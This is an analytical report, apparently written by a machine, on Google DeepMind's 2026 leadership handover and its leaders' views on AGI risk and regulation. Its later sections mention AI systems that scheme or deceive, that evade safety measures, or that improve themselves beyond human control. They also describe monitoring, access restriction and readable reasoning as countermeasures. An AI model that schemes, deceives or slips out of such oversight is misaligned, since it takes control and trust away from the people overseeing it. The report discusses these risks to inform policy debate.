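Google named no new chief executive for the lab but created the post of chair. DeepMind had not traditionally separated that post from its management, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. Hassabis's new title may suggest more power than it carries. A company's chair ordinarily leads a board that can usually dismiss the chief executive, but Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai, and the published notes mention no board for Hassabis to lead. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions. Hassabis can therefore advise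 against a decision but, as far as the public terms show, cannot stop it.

Dean left the same day, after 27 years at Google. He and Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran Google engineer, started Discovery Loop with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company is a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Google is an investor and supplies its computing power. Dean told the New York Times that a company outside Google could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

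A Google spokesperson told Axios that Dean's departure and Hassabis's move were not connected. No public evidence contradicts this, and Dean had few people reporting to him. Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's original technical co-leads, and Shazeer had left in June, so Kavukcuoglu was the only co-lead still at Google. Most of the project leaders whose rivalry had troubled Gemini had left, so that rivalry was largely over.

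Some of the departing leaders had also protected researchers working on projects unrelated to Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams, and some of their members worried that commercial work would crowd out other work. Alphabet's shares fell about 4 per cent that day.

### Did Hassabis choose to go?

Hassabis said he believed that AGI was close and wanted time to influence what came next. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody had forced him out. They said he had been handing his duties to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Albergotti had interviewed Hassabis in June and found him uninterested in discussing Google's AI products. The Information concluded that the news did not mean much because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day.

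The Financial Times gave a harsher account, based on a dozen people familiar with Google. According to OODA Loop's summary, *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside*, executives had become frustrated with Hassabis, and Google was moving control of its AI from London to California. Kavukcuoglu now works at a desk beside Brin's. One of Cai's sources likewise said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing, and another said some London leaders lost influence over Gemini after he moved.

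Google had commercial reasons to want someone like Kavukcuoglu. Its spending on data centres and equipment had just pushed its free cash flow below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004. Google Cloud could not rent customers the chips that DeepMind used for research, and the two had quarrelled over the supply. Kavukcuoglu was already DeepMind's main contact with the cloud business, and its senior managers expected him to ease the dispute. Reuters reported in 2025 that Hassabis had worked against some projects that could have earned Alphabet money, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

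The DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan saw the handover as one more step in a long process. One said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. Three said the lack of a new chief executive meant Google was partly absorbing the lab, and one of them called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". The engineers, who spoke anonymously, may know little about what Pichai and Hassabis said to each other, but they were well placed to notice who approved their work.

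Google denies that power is shifting to California, and most of the London leadership may stay, but the company has confirmed that Kavukcuoglu, who works at its headquarters there, has the final say. According to two of Cai's sources, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a staff meeting on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Cai does not identify the teams, so it is unclear whether any of them work on ethics or responsibility.

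Both accounts agree that authority passed to Kavukcuoglu over a year or more, and they differ mainly on whether Hassabis minded. The people who say he left willingly seem to be close to him and would want to protect his reputation, but his long-standing preference for science makes their story believable. It does not explain why Google left the chief executive's post empty, since Hassabis could have returned to research and Kavukcuoglu could have taken his title along with his duties. Most likely, Hassabis was ready to go and Google used the opportunity to bring the lab closer to the rest of the company.

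How much closer DeepMind moves to Google will depend partly on Kavukcuoglu, who has spent 13 years at the lab. In a memo to staff, he promised that its mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", but also said that the lab must work with "absolute intention and velocity". If speed and caution conflict, he will have to settle the matter directly with Pichai, with no DeepMind chief executive between them.

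### Gemini 4

Google's results improved quickly after the handover. Kavukcuoglu's post *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the first model of a new generation on 30 September, and Google released it on 13 October. Argon took first place on the Vals Index, which tests models on work in finance, law, tax and coding, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). The lab had fallen behind in coding, but with Argon, Google's own engineers submitted over 35 per cent more code written with AI agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, followed by 18 November.

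The handover deserves little of the credit for Gemini 4. Google had already announced in July that it was working on the model and called it its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Later training, which shapes how the model handles tasks such as coding, may have gone faster under a single leader, but no public evidence shows that it did. Kavukcuoglu himself deserves more credit because he had overseen Gemini for over a year, though for the same reason he shares the blame for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

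In a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu himself called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help researchers to design, train and debug the next models, which is more modest than the term's common meaning of AI that improves itself without human help. He said that humans would keep oversight of the process. Brin had been pushing Google to put more resources into recursive self-improvement for months before the handover, so this work also began while Hassabis was chief executive.

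## What the leaders have said about the risks of AGI

Shane Legg discussed self-improving AI in an interview in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old. He expected that the people who built a human-level system would scale it up well beyond human ability themselves, and that the machine would begin improving itself only after that. This is fairly close to the human-led self-improvement that Kavukcuoglu described in November 2026. Legg did not know how fast progress would be once the machine began improving itself. It might be very fast, or it might stall because even the best algorithms gained less and less from extra computing power.

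### Legg's forecasts

Legg has been forecasting AGI for longer than most people in the field. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), he came up with the term "AGI" in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, without knowing that Mark Gubrud had already used it.

At the end of 2009 he wrote a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, on when AGI would arrive. For ten years he had predicted 2025. He still thought that year the most likely, but his mean estimate was now 2028, because he saw some chance that AGI would not arrive until the 2030s. He was 90 per cent confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. His argument started from supercomputers, which he expected to reach a billion billion calculations per second by about 2020. They reached that speed in 2022. He looked to neuroscience for hints about the algorithms, whereas today's leading systems came mostly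 from training very large networks on text.

A commenter objected that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, strongly disagreed with these dates. Legg, who was about to co-found a company to build AGI, answered, "Let's hope that he's right," because he would have preferred AGI to arrive later.

In the 2011 interview he put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster. At the end of that year he predicted a "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came close to that description in 2022. It was a single network that could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

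Legg's even-odds date has hardly moved since, if by "human level" he meant what he now calls minimal AGI. In a December 2025 podcast he gave a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In 2011 he had called "human level" a vague term, and if he meant something closer to full AGI, his forecast is now several years later.

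### Legg on extinction and safety

Legg said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction, he replied that the chance of this happening within a year of human-level AI might be 5 per cent or might be 50, and that nobody had a good estimate. His figures apply only to badly built AI, and the range is too wide to be a useful forecast.

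Legg did not think that researchers could prove AI safe before building it. They had not agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so any abstract analysis would be shaky. This is a reason to study safety and build AI at the same time, as DeepMind has done. It is also a convenient position for somebody who wants to build AGI. But it has held up well over the last decade, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on models that did not exist in 2011. He also worried that by the time mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, companies and governments might panic and start an arms race.

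Two later papers made his concerns more precise. *Levels of AGI* (2023), which Legg wrote with Meredith Ringel Morris and others, replaced the question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale's six levels. Level 0 is no AI, and a level 5 system outperforms every human. A level 4 or "virtuoso" system performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *Levels of AGI* rates narrow and general systems separately, so AlphaGo could rate as a virtuoso at Go even though no general system came near that level.

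A second scale in the paper measures how much people let a system do by itself, from a tool that a person controls to an agent that acts alone. Each step brings different risks, and misalignment is mainly a risk at the last one. A lab can therefore reduce the danger from a very capable model by giving it less freedom, though customers who want agents will push for more.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long paper by Legg and many colleagues, deals with harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. It names four areas of risk:

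- Misuse, when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm.
- Misalignment, when the system itself knowingly does something its developers did not want.
- Mistakes, when the system causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks, when harm comes from the way many people, companies or AI systems interact and no single one of them is to blame.

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It recommends countering misuse by testing models early for dangerous capabilities, then using security and access limits to keep those capabilities from attackers. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model to pursue the right goals, partly by using AI to help people check work that is too complicated for them to judge alone. They then monitor the model and restrict what it can access, in case the training has failed.

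Alex Turner, who later resigned over the Pentagon deal, co-wrote the paper. Its measures against misuse could not have resolved his objection, because they keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, and the Pentagon is a customer. A race between companies is even harder for engineers to address, because it is a structural risk that no lab can remove by building its own models more carefully.

### The DeepMind Institute

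In September 2026 Legg became managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on what AGI will do to society and how people should prepare for it. He directs the institute with Hassabis and James Manyika. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that it also aims to make academic research accessible to the public and to show a range of opinions.

In the launch essay they wrote together, the three directors say they expect AI to close its remaining gaps with the human brain soon. Their concerns include cyberattacks, biological risks and a possible loss of control over self-improving systems. Other early essays compare eleven policies for an economy with AGI and argue that labs should keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it for scheming and deception.

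The DeepMind Institute says in a notice that its essays are not Google's official view. Its writers can therefore disagree with the company, but Google does not have to follow their recommendations.

Legg went a little further when he spoke to the Financial Times about the launch. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow its releases of the most capable models without pausing them. Legg called this "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. He also said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived. His support for slower releases was cautious, but he gave it as Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, two weeks before the company announced Gemini 4.

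### Hassabis's forecasts and the Einstein test

In May 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Legg, Ibrahim, Suleyman and Manyika also signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement quickly made the subject respectable in governments, but it was easy to sign because it didn't commit anyone to do anything.

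Hassabis has shortened his forecasts for the arrival of AGI. In March 2025 he told reporters that it was five to ten years away. A forum post from that autumn, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, quotes him as saying "probably three to five years". In September 2026 he said it was a few years away, at a summit in Scotland where King Charles warned AI leaders of existential dangers. Stan (2026), in *We will not lose control of our destiny*, reported that the summit produced no commitments. By October Hassabis's estimate was two to three years.

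Much of this change is due only to the passing of time. Three to five years from 2025 means 2028 to 2030, and two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 or 2029. The March 2025 range is the exception, since it ran to 2035. He has mostly dropped the possibility that AGI will take until the 2030s.

These dates are for a demanding kind of AGI. Hassabis asks whether an AI system could have discovered relativity with only the information Einstein had. In one version of the test, researchers would train a model only on material from 1911 or earlier and see whether it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He makes the same point with Go, saying that inventing the game is a different ability from playing it like a champion. In 2025 he thought AI was still far from this kind of invention.

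The forum post called it remarkable that Hassabis could say this and then forecast AGI within five years, and pointed out that many confident predictions about AI had failed. The two statements are compatible if he expects the missing ability to arrive quickly, but he needs a reason to expect that, and the test does not provide one. The test would also be hard to run, because people wrote far less before 1911 than a modern model needs for training. It is mainly useful for showing how much Hassabis means by AGI, and so how large a change he believes is two or three years away.

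### From CERN to a standards body

For years Hassabis wanted an international response. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world should start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports on the science. He hoped this would lead to an equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for AI safety research, and perhaps one day to an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2025 he spoke of a CERN for AGI itself, where countries would work together on the last steps. The founders had earlier hoped that a single careful team would do this work, and this was the same idea with governments in place of Google.

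In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis compares AGI to the discovery of fire and expects it to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He also describes an intense commercial and geopolitical race in which progress is "outpacing our understanding of the technology". He argues that cautious optimism is the sensible policy because nobody knows what will happen. He wants the United States to set up a standards body to test frontier models before companies release them.

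His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal agency. The AI version's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of its money would come from industry, because it would need expensive staff and a great deal of computing power.

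The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model above the threshold would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Labs would hand over each frontier model up to 30 days before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test it for serious dangers, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological threats. Some tests would be for deception or attempts to get around safety measures.

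The testers would revise the benchmarks about every three months at first. They would start by consulting the labs and later write their own secret tests, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Labs would take part voluntarily until the process was shown to work. After that, developers could deploy a frontier model in the United States only if it passed the tests. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

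In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the watchdog working "before year-end" and was encouraged by his talks with the American government. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, though their praise committed them to little while the scheme was voluntary. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan with those of the heads of the other two leading labs. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Altman favoured an American-led international forum.

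The voluntary start is a weakness, because a lab that was behind its rivals or had a worrying model could decline to take part. FINRA has power because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* raises another difficulty, that China has no obvious reason to listen to an American body. Hassabis's answer is partly commercial, since a foreign lab would eventually need a pass to deploy in the American market. That requirement would not stop the lab from releasing its model elsewhere.

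The body's check, in the last 30 days before release, would also come late for the self-improving systems the essay warns about. A lab would use such a system on its own research long before offering it to the public. The power to coordinate a slowdown might cover this case, if the body had some way of knowing what was happening inside the labs.

### Wrong regulation and no regulation

In October 2026, three months after calling for urgent action, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that the wrong regulation would be worse than none. This can look like a change of mind.

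He had always wanted a particular kind of regulation. At an event in June, he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the labs and asked for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The essay proposes something similar, with tests that change every few months, an exemption for small developers, and no compulsory rules until the tests work. Someone who fears bad rules could consistently support all of this.

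So the two positions can be reconciled, but the October remark still weakens the case for acting soon. Any first attempt to regulate a technology this new will be partly wrong, and a company that dislikes a bill can always say it is the wrong regulation. If AGI is two or three years away, there is little time to find the right one. The best evidence of what Hassabis means will be whether he supports compulsory testing of AI models, including Google's own, when a government proposes it.

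On 28 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, spoke to Hassabis and Amodei about what they were seeing in their research. Two days later Burnham said that AI which builds itself without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He called for an international agreement under which humans could notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and people who might do harm would be kept from dangerous uses of AI. He wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027.

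Hassabis shared the statement that evening. He wrote that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were essential, and that he looked forward to working with governments to find the right balance, according to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026). His post clearly supported the principle but did not commit Google to anything. It came one day after Kavukcuoglu's interview on recursive self-improvement appeared. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps human researchers, while Burnham was talking about AI that no longer needs them. A lab could move gradually from the first to the second, and Kavukcuoglu would decide how far Google DeepMind should go.

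### Kavukcuoglu, Ibrahim and Suleyman

Kavukcuoglu is known to have said far less about these dangers than Hassabis or Legg. When he and Hassabis introduced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, they acknowledged that AI agents raise new safety questions and described the lab's internal reviews. He promised responsible AI in an August 2026 memo and human oversight in a November interview. These assurances were brief, and he didn't say what result would make him delay a model. That omission matters more for him than it would for the others because he now runs model development.

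Ibrahim signed the 2023 statement, and her contribution since then has been mostly practical, through the lab's review council and her readiness job.

After leaving Google, Suleyman argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that governments and companies must find a way to contain AI and synthetic biology, but said he was not sure they could. That October he and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, proposed an international panel of experts to report on AI's risks. At Microsoft he has warned against building AI that seems conscious, because people would start to campaign for its rights. In November 2025 he set up a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence, which would be very capable in fields such as medicine but stay within limits that people set. The following month he said Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control.

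### Warning about a race while running in it

Critics find it hard to take such warnings seriously from people racing to build AGI. Google gave them a reason for doubt in March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the first safety report on it. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a promise made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments. In his essay, Hassabis now asks every frontier lab to publish technical details of its models as good practice.

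*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on the essay, discusses Hassabis's proposal alongside Google's military contract with the Pentagon and calls the story of the sale "a cautionary tale". Readers may therefore question how far they can trust his present assurances.

The leaders reply that AGI will come whether or not they build it, and that careful people should be leading the field when it does. They also expect enormous benefits, especially in medicine and science, which a halt would delay. A single lab that stopped would lose its influence and change little, since its rivals would carry on. In January 2026 Hassabis told Bloomberg that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. His standards body would at least have the power to coordinate a slower pace.

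The argument against stopping alone is convincing. When Google fell behind on coding for a few months in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did not wait for it. But the leaders of every large lab can make the same argument, and together they produce the race that each regrets. DeepMind bears more responsibility for that race than most, because Musk helped found OpenAI largely in response to DeepMind and its owner, Google.

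Outside pressure is the obvious way out. Sebastian Mallaby, who knows Hassabis's thinking better than most outsiders, said in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that governments should regulate soon and that Europe would have to follow the American lead. The leaders' warnings are useful here, even if their motives are mixed, because a government that wants to act can now quote the people who built the technology. It will also have to deal with Google as a company, where Hassabis and Legg can argue for a slowdown but Pichai and Kavukcuoglu would have to hold back the models.
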